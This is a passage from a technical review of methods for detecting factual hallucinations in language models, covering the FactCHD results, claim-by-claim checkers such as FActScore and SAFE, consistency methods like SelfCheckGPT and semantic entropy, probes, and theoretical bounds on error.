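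A model can also give a correct verdict with an invented justification. Chen and colleagues show a tuned Alpaca model's output for the claim that the actor Rick Yune was on a series that was cancelled on December 12. The model correctly returned FACTUAL, but its explanation gave the series as *The Blacklist* and the year of cancellation as 2014. *The Blacklist* ran until 2023. The series was actually *Marco Polo*, which Netflix cancelled in December 2016. An explanation like this has the same actor's name, date and template as a correct one.

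FactCHD's verdict and explanation scores are only loosely connected. Of the five models tested without examples or tuning, Llama2-7B-chat had the lowest verdict score, 5.77, and the highest explanation score, 29.41. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 52.82 for verdicts and 24.03 for explanations. Four worked examples, which showed text-davinci-003 the template, raised its explanation score from 19.57 to 44.45 but its verdict score by less than 2 points. FEVER's evidence rule, by contrast, ties the verdict to the evidence.

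The gold explanations are imperfect. In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, grade them for factuality, with an average score of 2.25 out of 3. However, GPT-4o is a weak judge of this material, since it correctly labeled only 61.2% of FactCHD's test items when the same study used it as a detector.

### Prompting, tuning and outside evidence

Chen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and three open 7-billion-weight models. Alpaca and Vicuna are variants of Meta's first LLaMA model that other groups had trained to follow instructions. The average FactCls scores were:

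| | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 52.82 | 50.98 | 23.10 | 28.84 | 5.77 |
| Four examples | 61.04 | 52.88 | 28.34 | 35.14 | 30.25 |
| Search results | 68.63 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Detection tuning | not tested | not tested | 70.66 | 69.58 | 74.73 |
| Tuning with Wikipedia text | not tested | not tested | 71.32 | 70.86 | 75.86 |

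The four examples in the prompt raised Llama2-7B-chat's score from 5.77 to 30.25. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns better from examples than Alpaca and Vicuna do. It may simply have started returning NON-FACTUAL more often, since two of the four examples have that label. Labeling a random 22% of items NON-FACTUAL would give the same score.

Detection tuning had a much larger effect. Each training sample contained the instruction to act as a "fallacy finder", the question and response, and a target output with the label followed by the gold explanation. The models learned to label responses and explain the labels at the same time through LoRA. The training script for Alpaca uses a LoRA rank of 16 and up to ten passes over the data. All three tuned models scored above 66.7, which no model had done with instructions or examples alone.

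Scores differed widely between patterns. The tuned Llama2-7B-chat scored 77.41 on vanilla items and 78.68 on set operations, but 67.70 on multi-hop items and 62.27 on comparisons. If those subsets are balanced, it did barely better on multi-hop items than a detector that flags everything, and worse on comparisons. Vicuna scored 67.34 on comparisons but only 50.36 on set operations. A model that had learned to check facts in general would presumably score more evenly, though these differences could also come from how readily each model flags each kind of item.

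Comparisons were hardest for GPT-3.5-turbo too, which scored 16.66 with instructions only, 32.20 with four examples and 44.08 with search results. Its average score was 7.59 points higher with search results than with four examples.

Wikipedia helped the tuned models far less. Chen and colleagues retrieved paragraphs by their wording and supplied them during tuning, which added between 0.66 and 1.28 points. They attribute the small gain to the simple retrieval method and to Wikipedia's poor coverage of many items' subjects. One version of the paper describes using two paragraphs per item and the other describes five, but both report the same scores, so it's unclear which set-up produced them.

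Model size mattered mainly before tuning. Moving from 7 to 13 billion weights clearly improved detection with instructions or examples, and the untuned 13-billion-weight Alpaca overtook ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues think the shared prompt may have suited Alpaca better. After tuning, the larger models had little advantage. In the 2023 version, Chen and colleagues present this as encouraging, because small models would suffice as detectors. In the published version, they are more pessimistic about the same result, concluding that tuning larger models may bring limited benefit and that better detection will need another approach. The experiment gives weak support for either conclusion, because the larger models were less than twice the size of the smaller ones.

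### Supplying the facts, and removing the question

A detector can fail because it lacks the facts or because it misuses them. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues tuned Alpaca-7B with the gold evidence included, meaning the facts ChatGPT had used to build each item. In another run, they removed the question.

| Tuned Alpaca-7B | Vanilla | Multi-hop | Comparison | Set operation | Average |
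|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and response | 73.16 | 63.34 | 69.92 | 68.18 | 70.66 |
| With gold evidence | 82.68 | 96.10 | 70.50 | 87.90 | 83.56 |
| Without the question | 39.00 | 10.04 | 9.24 | 9.52 | 30.48 |

On multi-hop items, gold evidence raised the score from 63.34 to 96.10. The model could evidently follow a chain of facts once it had them, so its earlier errors came mostly from missing knowledge. This setting is favourable because the evidence contains the links of the chain and nearly nothing else. Retrieved Wikipedia text raised the same model's score to only 67.30. Over all patterns, retrieval improved the score about a twentieth as much as gold evidence did. Finding evidence was also the weak point of FEVER's first system.

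Comparisons were the exception, as the model's score rose by just over half a point when it was given the relevant numbers (the 2023 version reports a slight drop, to 69.50). The model probably hadn't learned to compare quantities reliably, though it was a small model from 2023 and later ones may not have the same limitation. Labels that depend on the sampled facts, like the one for Zambia, can't explain the result, because the model now saw those facts. On vanilla items the score reached only 82.68, so much of the error there also came from something other than missing evidence.

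Removing the question cut the average to 30.48, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the question carries essential information. This is plainly true for some items, such as "His first wife was psychotherapist Shelley Wright", which can't be checked without knowing whose wife is meant. But the score on vanilla responses also fell, from 73.16 to 39.00, even though these are typically complete claims, like the one about Tata Motors, and lose almost nothing without the question.

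The size of the drop is also suspicious because a model that flagged every response as false would score about 66.7. The version without questions scored around 10 on three of the patterns, so it must have labelled nearly all of their false responses as factual. Its results resemble those of the untuned Alpaca with four examples, which averaged 28.34. This suggests that the tuning failed, or that the test prompts differed from the training prompts, since the paper mentions removing the question only for tuning. In either case, the 40-point drop would be a poor measure of how much the question helps.

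It also leaves open whether the labels can be predicted from the wording of the responses alone, as they often could from the wording of claims in FEVER. A response-only model would have tested for this shortcut if its training had clearly succeeded.

### Truth-Triangulator

Chen and colleagues combined a search-based model with a tuned one in a system called Truth-Triangulator, because search results can be incomplete or misleading and a tuned model without search depends on what it has stored. The Truth Seeker is GPT-3.5-turbo with a search engine, and the Truth Guardian is the tuned Llama2-7B-chat. Each returns a verdict and an explanation. A third model, the Fact Verdict Manager, is ChatGPT fine-tuned on just over ten examples. It uses both responses and the retrieved text to make the final decision.

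The paper illustrates the system with a question about the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The response names Queen Urraca of Castile, who was in fact his wife. The Guardian returned FACTUAL with an explanation citing supporting evidence, though it had received none. The Seeker retrieved a text that describes Afonso as the son of King Sancho I and Queen Dulcia, and returned NON-FACTUAL. The Manager chose the Seeker's verdict. Its stated reasons were that the retrieved text supported this verdict and that the Guardian had not used outside evidence.

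The example shows how the system can correct a confident mistake, but it is an easy case for the Manager because only one of the two explanations comes with a source. If the search had returned a page that confused Afonso's wife with his mother, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong verdict. Deciding when to trust the Guardian over a retrieved text is harder, and the paper contains no example of that. In its other worked case, about the first wife of the television presenter Jeff Probst, both models had already given the correct verdict.

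On the benchmark, Truth-Triangulator reached an average FactCls of 78.15, the highest in the paper for any system that did not receive the gold evidence:

| | Vanilla | Multi-hop | Comparison | Set operation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo with search | 69.71 | 69.92 | 44.08 | 74.21 | 68.63 |
| Tuned Llama2-7B-chat | 77.41 | 67.70 | 62.27 | 78.68 | 74.73 |
| Truth-Triangulator | 80.97 | 75.01 | 66.27 | 80.87 | 78.15 |

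The full system scored higher than both of its components on every pattern, so the Manager did more than copy the better one. Multi-hop items improved most, by about 5 points over the Seeker. On comparison items, the system was still behind the tuned Alpaca, which scored 69.92 without any search. On average, the system scored 3.42 points higher than the tuned Llama2, but only 2.29 points higher than the tuned Llama2 with Wikipedia text. It requires a web search and three model outputs for every item.

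The explanations did not improve on ExpMatch, the benchmark's own measure, where Truth-Triangulator scored 52.52 and the tuned Llama2 scored 53.71. They were not necessarily worse, because ExpMatch lowers the score for every departure from the gold explanations. In the Afonso case, the Manager's response begins with its role and its "thorough analysis", and spends a sentence comparing the other two models. The gold explanations include nothing similar. The tuned Llama2 had learned to write in their template. A human rating of whether the explanations were true would have been more informative, but the paper includes none.

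### How far the scores carry beyond the benchmark

ChatGPT generated FactCHD's training and test sets from the same sources, following the same instructions. A model tuned on 51,383 such samples can learn patterns that help only on this test, such as how ChatGPT tends to alter dates or which types of fact it tends to falsify. The 2023 version describes rules that limit overlap between groups of sampled facts, but these don't remove the patterns in ChatGPT's writing.

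Chen and colleagues offer the cases of Afonso II and Jeff Probst as evidence that Truth-Triangulator works on real ChatGPT errors outside the benchmark, but they report no score on a larger sample of such errors. Both cases test the combined system, and the tuned model alone got one of them wrong.

Later results on FactCHD give some indication of how much the shared origin helps. Xu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5, a newer model with 14 billion weights, on about 90,000 samples from other datasets, with false versions written by GPT-4o. Without any training on FactCHD, it scored 66.82, about what a system would score by flagging everything on a balanced test. The tuned Llama2-7B-chat, an older model half the size, had scored 74.73 after training on FactCHD. The models differ in more than their training data, so the 8-point gap is only a rough guide, but it fits the suspicion that part of the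 2023 result came from familiarity with the benchmark.

General models did not do better. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 51.89 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from late 2024, scored 62.98. Lee and colleagues instead reported accuracy, which was 61.2% for GPT-4o and 70.3% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model they had tuned partly on FactCHD. If the two GPT-4o figures describe the same behaviour on a balanced test, the model caught about 42% of the false responses and wrongly flagged 19% of the true ones. This is an estimate because the prompts differed. On this estimate, GPT-4o missed most false responses, as the untuned chat models of 2023 did, although some of those verdicts may have been factually correct and wrong only by FactCHD's labels.

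## Checking claim by claim and checking for consistency, 2023 to 2024

Two other families of methods need no labelled errors, unlike FactCHD's tuned detectors. Claim-by-claim methods split a response into claims and look for evidence on each one. Consistency methods compare a model's repeated answers to the same question.

### FActScore and a five-claim biography

A single verdict is of little use for a long response, because most long responses mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 separate facts in the average ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They therefore scored biographies by the share of claims that Wikipedia supports:

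f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

Here y is the response, A is the list of claims in it and C is the knowledge source. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count.

Suppose a model writes, "Mary I became Queen of England in July 1553. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn, and learned chess as a child." Suppose also that Wikipedia's article on Mary doesn't mention chess.

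| Claim | Evidence in Wikipedia | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mary I was Queen of England | Agrees | Supported |
| Mary I became queen in July 1553 | Agrees | Supported |
| Mary I's father was Henry VIII | Agrees | Supported |
| Mary I's mother was Anne Boleyn | Names Catherine of Aragon | Not supported |
| Mary I learned chess as a child | None | Not supported |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. In the automatic version, a language model splits the text into claims. For each claim, a search step retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a second model uses them to label the claim "True" or "False".

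The claims about Anne Boleyn and chess get the same label, although only the first contradicts a known fact. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity AI, a chatbot with a search engine, and found a contradicting Wikipedia sentence for only 13. They also searched the wider web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about little-known people, and found that 3 were true.

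With human labels, the older OpenAI model InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. Annotators labelled irrelevant facts separately, but these still count in the denominator and so lower the scores. Perplexity AI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Leaving out irrelevant facts would raise its score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%.

The automatic version works far better with documents than without. When ChatGPT judged claims from biographies it had written, its F1 for finding unsupported claims was 25.4 from memory and 80.2 with Wikipedia passages. A detector can estimate a model's overall score well and still be wrong about many individual claims. A smaller model, combined with a second test based on word probabilities, had an F1 of 70.5, but its estimate of ChatGPT's overall score was off by 0.4 points, compared with 6.8 points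 when ChatGPT was the judge. The smaller model's mistakes went in both directions and cancelled out, while ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims.

### What FacTool, RefChecker and SAFE changed

Wikipedia can't show whether a program runs or a sum is right, so *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) uses a different tool for each type of text. For answers to factual questions, ChatGPT extracts claims of up to 15 words. A model then writes two Google queries for each claim, compares the claim with the results, and explains and tries to correct any error it finds. For arithmetic, the system turns a statement such as 30 / 3 = 10 into a line of Python and runs it. For literature reviews, it looks up each cited title, year and list of authors in Google Scholar. This can catch an invented reference, but not a real paper cited for something it doesn't show.

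For code, FacTool has a model write three test inputs and three solutions of its own, and treats the majority output as correct. If two of those solutions share a mistake, a correct program fails the check. This part of FacTool relies on agreement instead of evidence, so it has the same weakness as the consistency methods.

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) extracts claims as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Mary I, daughter of, Anne Boleyn), instead of short phrases, because short phrases are hard to define and often overlap. A checker then decides whether a reference text supports the triplet, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. FActScore does not distinguish between the last two. Annotators labelled about 11,000 triplets from 2,100 responses by seven models. Two people labelled 23% of the triplets and agreed on 95% of these.

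Some models again had difficulty with the undecided label. Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, had an F1 below 20% on it because it tended to label such triplets as contradictions, relying on its stored knowledge instead of the reference.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, extended FActScore to other subjects by replacing Wikipedia with Google Search. It splits the text with FActScore's instructions, rewrites vague references such as "she" as names, and drops claims that it judges irrelevant. It then searches for evidence on each remaining claim. SAFE also lowers the score of a response that is accurate but too short. If a response has n claims, of which the evidence supports S, and a full answer should contain K supported claims, then

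P = S / n

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 10, the biography of Mary has a precision P of 0.6 and a recall R of 0.3, so its F1@10 is 0.4. The choice of K can change the score substantially. Bang and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised SAFE for extracting unverifiable claims, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to resolve pronouns, so it does not need SAFE's rewriting step. Annotators preferred SAFE's lists of claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

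They also had people check 320 of VeriScore's claims against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% undecided. Contradictions were rare, as with the encyclopedia articles in *LLMpedia*. Song and colleagues then merged contradicted and undecided claims into one "unsupported" label, so a low VeriScore is mainly a sign of missing support.

VeriScore is now widely used. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adopts VeriScore's precision score but replaces recall with a count of supported claims, because K is a poor estimate of how many claims a full answer needs. *ElementCheck* (2026) still uses SAFE as a baseline, along with VeriFastScore, a trained model that extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes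 FActScore's way of splitting text as specific to biographies.

### How the split changes the score

The biography of Mary gets a different score for each way of dividing it, although the text and the evidence stay the same:

| Unit of checking | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Sentences | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The five claims above | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| The five claims, plus "England is a country" and "Henry VIII was a man" | 5 of 7 | 71% |

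The last row is hardly an exaggeration. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number", and that it split one phrase about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. So one phrase can count four times, and trivial claims raise the score of any response.

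FActScore's human-labelled data include a similar case. One sentence says that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in three television shows, and Wikipedia supports one of these appearances. Counting only the appearances gives a score of 33%. The annotators listed eight facts, including what the title of one show stands for and that each of the three is a television show. Wikipedia supports four of the eight, so the sentence scores 50%.

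Hu and colleagues tested how the way a response is divided affects detection. They divided the same responses in different ways, ran seven checkers on the parts, and gave each response the worst verdict any of its parts received. Checking sentences raised macro-F1 by about 5 points compared with judging the whole response. Checking short phrases of the kind FActScore uses scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped. Checking triplets did best, scoring about 10 points higher than judging whole responses. However, the human labels in this test were for triplets, which may have favoured that method.

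A finer split can also lose information. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. If the original sentence gave a date, the triplet omits it, even though the verdict depends on it. Scores from different splitting methods are therefore not comparable, even for the same text.

### PanCanBench: two judges must agree

Zhao, Damle and colleagues (March 2026) used claim-by-claim checking in *PanCanBench*, a medical benchmark of 282 questions that patients and their families had put to a pancreatic cancer helpline. After 22 models answered the questions, a model split each answer into claims. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, judged each claim independently, and a claim counted as an error only if both called it incorrect.

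The main measure, the share of responses with at least one error, ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In one answer, the Llama model defined stage III pancreatic cancer as cancer that has spread to distant organs. That is stage IV, which doctors generally consider incurable, while some stage III patients may still be candidates for curative treatment.

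The agreement rule matters because one false alarm is enough to mark a whole response as wrong, and a single answer can contain more than 40 claims. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. With one judge, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 true claims is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

If two judges make their mistakes independently, both reject the same true claim only 0.25% of the time, and the chance falls to about 0.10. Real judges are less independent, since they may find the same web pages. The rule also leaves an error uncounted whenever either judge misses it.

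To validate the method, Zhao and colleagues checked 100 responses by hand, half from GPT-5 and half from Llama-3.1-8B. In the text, they report a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%, but the labels in their results table imply the reverse. The rates in the text are more plausible. They mean that the judges caught 30 of the 31 responses with errors and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 69. If the table's labels were right, 69 responses would have contained errors, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 53.8% for the worst model in the study.

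The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro warrants more caution because Gemini was also one of the judges, so its errors counted only if it rejected them itself. Web search reduces this problem, but the validation sample included no Gemini responses.

Even with these precautions, some of the counted errors are not contradictions. For example, the claim that managing type 2 diabetes can reduce the risk of pancreatic cancer is listed as incorrect because researchers don't yet know which disease causes the other, or whether they share a cause. That makes the claim unsupported, but doesn't establish that it is false.

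### SelfCheckGPT: asking the same model again

Claim-by-claim checking fails when no suitable document exists or the search misses it. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead compares the model's own answers, since invented details tend to vary from one answer to the next.

The method takes the response under test and has the same model answer the prompt 20 more times, with a setting that makes its choice of words more random. Another model then reads each new answer and decides whether it supports a given sentence of the original response. The score for sentence i is the average

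S(i) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

where x is 0 if the new answer supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the checking model gives no clear reply. Suppose the sentence names Anne Boleyn as Mary's mother, and 16 of the 20 new answers name Catherine of Aragon while 4 repeat the error. The score is 16/20 = 0.8, which marks the sentence as doubtful.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, with human labels for all 1,908 sentences. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.42 for finding sentences with errors, but a random ranking would already score 72.96 because 73% of the sentences contained errors. The best score from GPT-3's own word probabilities was 87.51. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.19, against 29.72 for chance, on the harder task of finding wholly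 invented sentences in passages that were not invented throughout.

Checking against a document still worked better than checking against repeated answers. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the method's passage scores and human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Min and colleagues compared the two approaches on ChatGPT's biographies, using the same small model as the judge. The judge's F1 for finding unsupported claims was 48.4 with repeated answers and 61.9 with retrieved passages. They suggest that self-checking had looked stronger in the earlier test because that test used better-known people.

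### Semantic entropy

A model's repeated answers to a question can differ in wording but mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" do. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure that ignores these differences in wording, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it into a detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

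The detector samples ten answers to a question. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, a judgement that it leaves to a language model. It then computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's word probabilities are available, they determine p(c). Otherwise p(c) is simply the share of answers in the group, and this version performed about as well.

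Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. A model sometimes named this target and sometimes a different mutation, G12D. Ten answers could be distributed as follows:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All name G12C, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Six name G12C, three name G12D, one names another protein | 0.90 |
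| All ten name different targets | 2.30 |
| All name G12D | 0 |

The entropy in the second row is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1). Computing entropy over wordings instead of meanings would give 2.30 in the first row too, falsely flagging a correct answer.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, clearly better than the 0.691 for entropy over wordings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy therefore still put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

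The score applies to the question more than to any one answer. In the second row of the table, the correct answer, G12C, and a wrong answer, G12D, both have an entropy of 0.90. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues made the test more specific by combining it with claim splitting. They extracted 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim.

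Grouping can also separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The detector put these in different groups and reported high uncertainty about a correct answer. Kernel language entropy, a later variant described in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), replaces the groups with a network of weighted links. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so these two answers would get a weaker link instead of none.

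Researchers are still refining semantic entropy. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their numerical representations, so no model has to judge whether one answer implies another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls semantic entropy the foundational work of its kind and cites a finding that two common approximations underestimate it.

### Why a repeated falsehood passes

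In the last row of the sotorasib table, the model gives the wrong answer ten times and the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so replacing a true answer with a false one throughout doesn't change it. Taking more samples doesn't help. SelfCheckGPT has the same problem, because a false sentence that all 20 new answers repeat gets a perfect score of 0.

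Farquhar and colleagues explicitly target only what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data. These learned errors are an important part of fact-conflicting hallucination, and better grouping or more accurate entropy estimates cannot reveal them.

A stable error can come from a learned association rather than a false statement in the training data. Min and colleagues report a case in which self-checking accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, though Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. They attribute the mistake to a strong association between names and nationalities.

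### Reading the model's activations

Another kind of detector, the probe, is a small classifier that takes the language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, and predicts whether the text is true. Unlike the other methods in this section, a probe needs labelled examples, but it leaves the language model unchanged and adds little computation.

Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe for comparison. It reached an AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did worse when trained and tested on questions from different datasets. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) tried 130 probe designs that combine information from many layers, and the best reached an F1 of 0.82 on HaluEval. But his probes did not generalize to other benchmarks. They may have learned features of a particular dataset, such as the greater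 length of HaluEval's false answers.

Preiß also tested whether probes could find the exact false words in longer texts with hidden errors. Accuracy reached 96%, but the probes did not locate the false spans precisely. Almost all the words in these texts are outside the false spans, so a probe can reach high accuracy by marking very few words as false.

### What each method offers as a justification

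Claim-by-claim methods can return a verdict for each claim, along with the passage used to reach it. For the biography of Mary, a reader would see that her mother's name is wrong and that Wikipedia gives it as Catherine of Aragon. FacTool adds an explanation and a proposed correction. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that RefChecker's support for tracing a verdict to its source is still rudimentary.

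SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy each return a score, so anyone who wants a verdict has to choose a cut-off, and choosing a good one requires some labelled examples. The sampled answers can show a reader where the model gives different answers, such as G12C and G12D, but not which one is right. A probe's score is even harder to interpret, because it comes from thousands of activations that have no obvious meaning to a reader.

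Evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In the Samuel Oboh case, a model that received passages from his Wikipedia page also accepted the claim that he is Nigerian. However, a reader who sees a passage that calls him a Canadian architect can overrule the detector, and couldn't do so from a score alone.

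## What theory says about telling true statements from false ones, 2025

Experiments on particular datasets can't show whether a better detector is possible. Two theoretical papers approach this question with proofs about idealised models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates how well a model can tell valid statements from errors to how often it writes errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector trained only on true statements can learn to recognise a hallucinating model.

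### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible statements into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. The training data contain only valid statements, each with some probability p(x). The model learns its own probabilities p̂(x), and its generation error, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model itself serves as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of items that this rule labels wrongly, then

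err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, or two valid responses if "I don't know" counts.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training distribution above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. Calibration here means matching a distribution, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish from confidence that reflects correctness. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached its optimum.

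The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. An erroneous statement above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the classification error, because erroneous statements make up half the test and are all equally likely. But the model generates that statement with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error.

Below the threshold, the misclassified items are valid statements to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose they make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model then also generates statements below the threshold 20% of the time. Very little of this output can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 20% must be false.

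### Two models with opposite weaknesses

Take 1,000 people, each with one true birthday statement and 364 false ones. All the true statements are equally likely to appear in the training data, but 200 of them happen not to. A model reproduces the 800 birthdays it has seen, and spends the other 20% of its output guessing dates for the remaining 200 people. Each guess has a probability of 0.2 / (200 × 365), or 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects every statement about these people, including the true ones. That makes err_iiv 0.10, and since δ is 0 here,

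err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1,000/364,000 = 0.197

The actual generation error is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

A calibrated model that classifies poorly must generate errors, but one that classifies well can still generate many. A second model could write one particular false birthday half the time and divide the rest of its output among the 1,000 correct birthdays. It would still classify almost perfectly, misclassifying only one of the 364,000 possible errors. Its δ would also be 0, because everything it writes, including every true statement, is above the threshold.

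| | Model that guesses unseen birthdays | Model that repeats one false birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Generation error | 19.9% | 50% |
| Share of its own false output that the classifier flags | 100% | 0% |

The last row matters most for detection. The guessing model's probabilities identify all of its false statements, and the only statements it misclassifies are true ones that it rarely writes. The repeating model does far better on Is-It-Valid but detects none of its own errors. Semantic entropy misses the same kind of error. So the inequality limits generation, but doesn't by itself limit how well a detector can find errors in a model's output.

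### Facts that memory cannot supply

One step in the analysis does apply to detectors. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model's probabilities can't depend on it, so the true date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. However the classifier labels the 365 dates, its expected error is then one half on a test of the true date against a random false one. The same holds for any other detector that relies only on those training data, however large it is.

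To estimate how much a model has not seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, sr, approximates the probability that the next fact will be new. For birthdays, their bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%, where N is the number of training examples. They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. The correction terms can be large, however. With δ at 0, the guaranteed error is 18.0% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for one million. The bound has nothing to say about country capitals, which appear many times in training data and which models rarely get wrong.

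Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the bound (2024) has the opposite weakness. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it becomes vacuous for large enough training sets unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities.

These results describe pretrained models, while most detectors are chat models. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which can make δ large and the bound weak. They also describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know". This system does not violate the bound because it is badly calibrated. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a model trained not to hallucinate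 should be poorly calibrated in this sense. It attributes the errors that remain after later training largely to benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

A model can also misjudge statements when its training data cover every fact. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyzes a model with limited memory, a finite list of facts and error-free data. Every statement outside the list counts as false, so the model could reject everything it hasn't seen. Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible statements, the best use of the memory is to be confident about all the facts and equally confident about some falsehoods. Under the standard measure of prediction error, this is more efficient than forgetting a few facts or being slightly unsure of everything.

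The cost of avoiding these mistakes is easiest to see for a detector that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the falsehoods. It needs about

log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact

A detector that accepts a fraction ε = 0.1% of falsehoods needs about 10 bits per fact, and each halving of ε adds one more bit per fact. If there are a million facts and a trillion plausible falsehoods, this detector accepts a billion falsehoods. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

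The memory limit applies to any detector that turns a model's stored knowledge into a score and applies a cut-off. Moving the cut-off to accept fewer falsehoods makes the detector reject more facts, and vice versa. A search engine avoids the limit because it stores the facts outside the model.

### Learning from true statements alone

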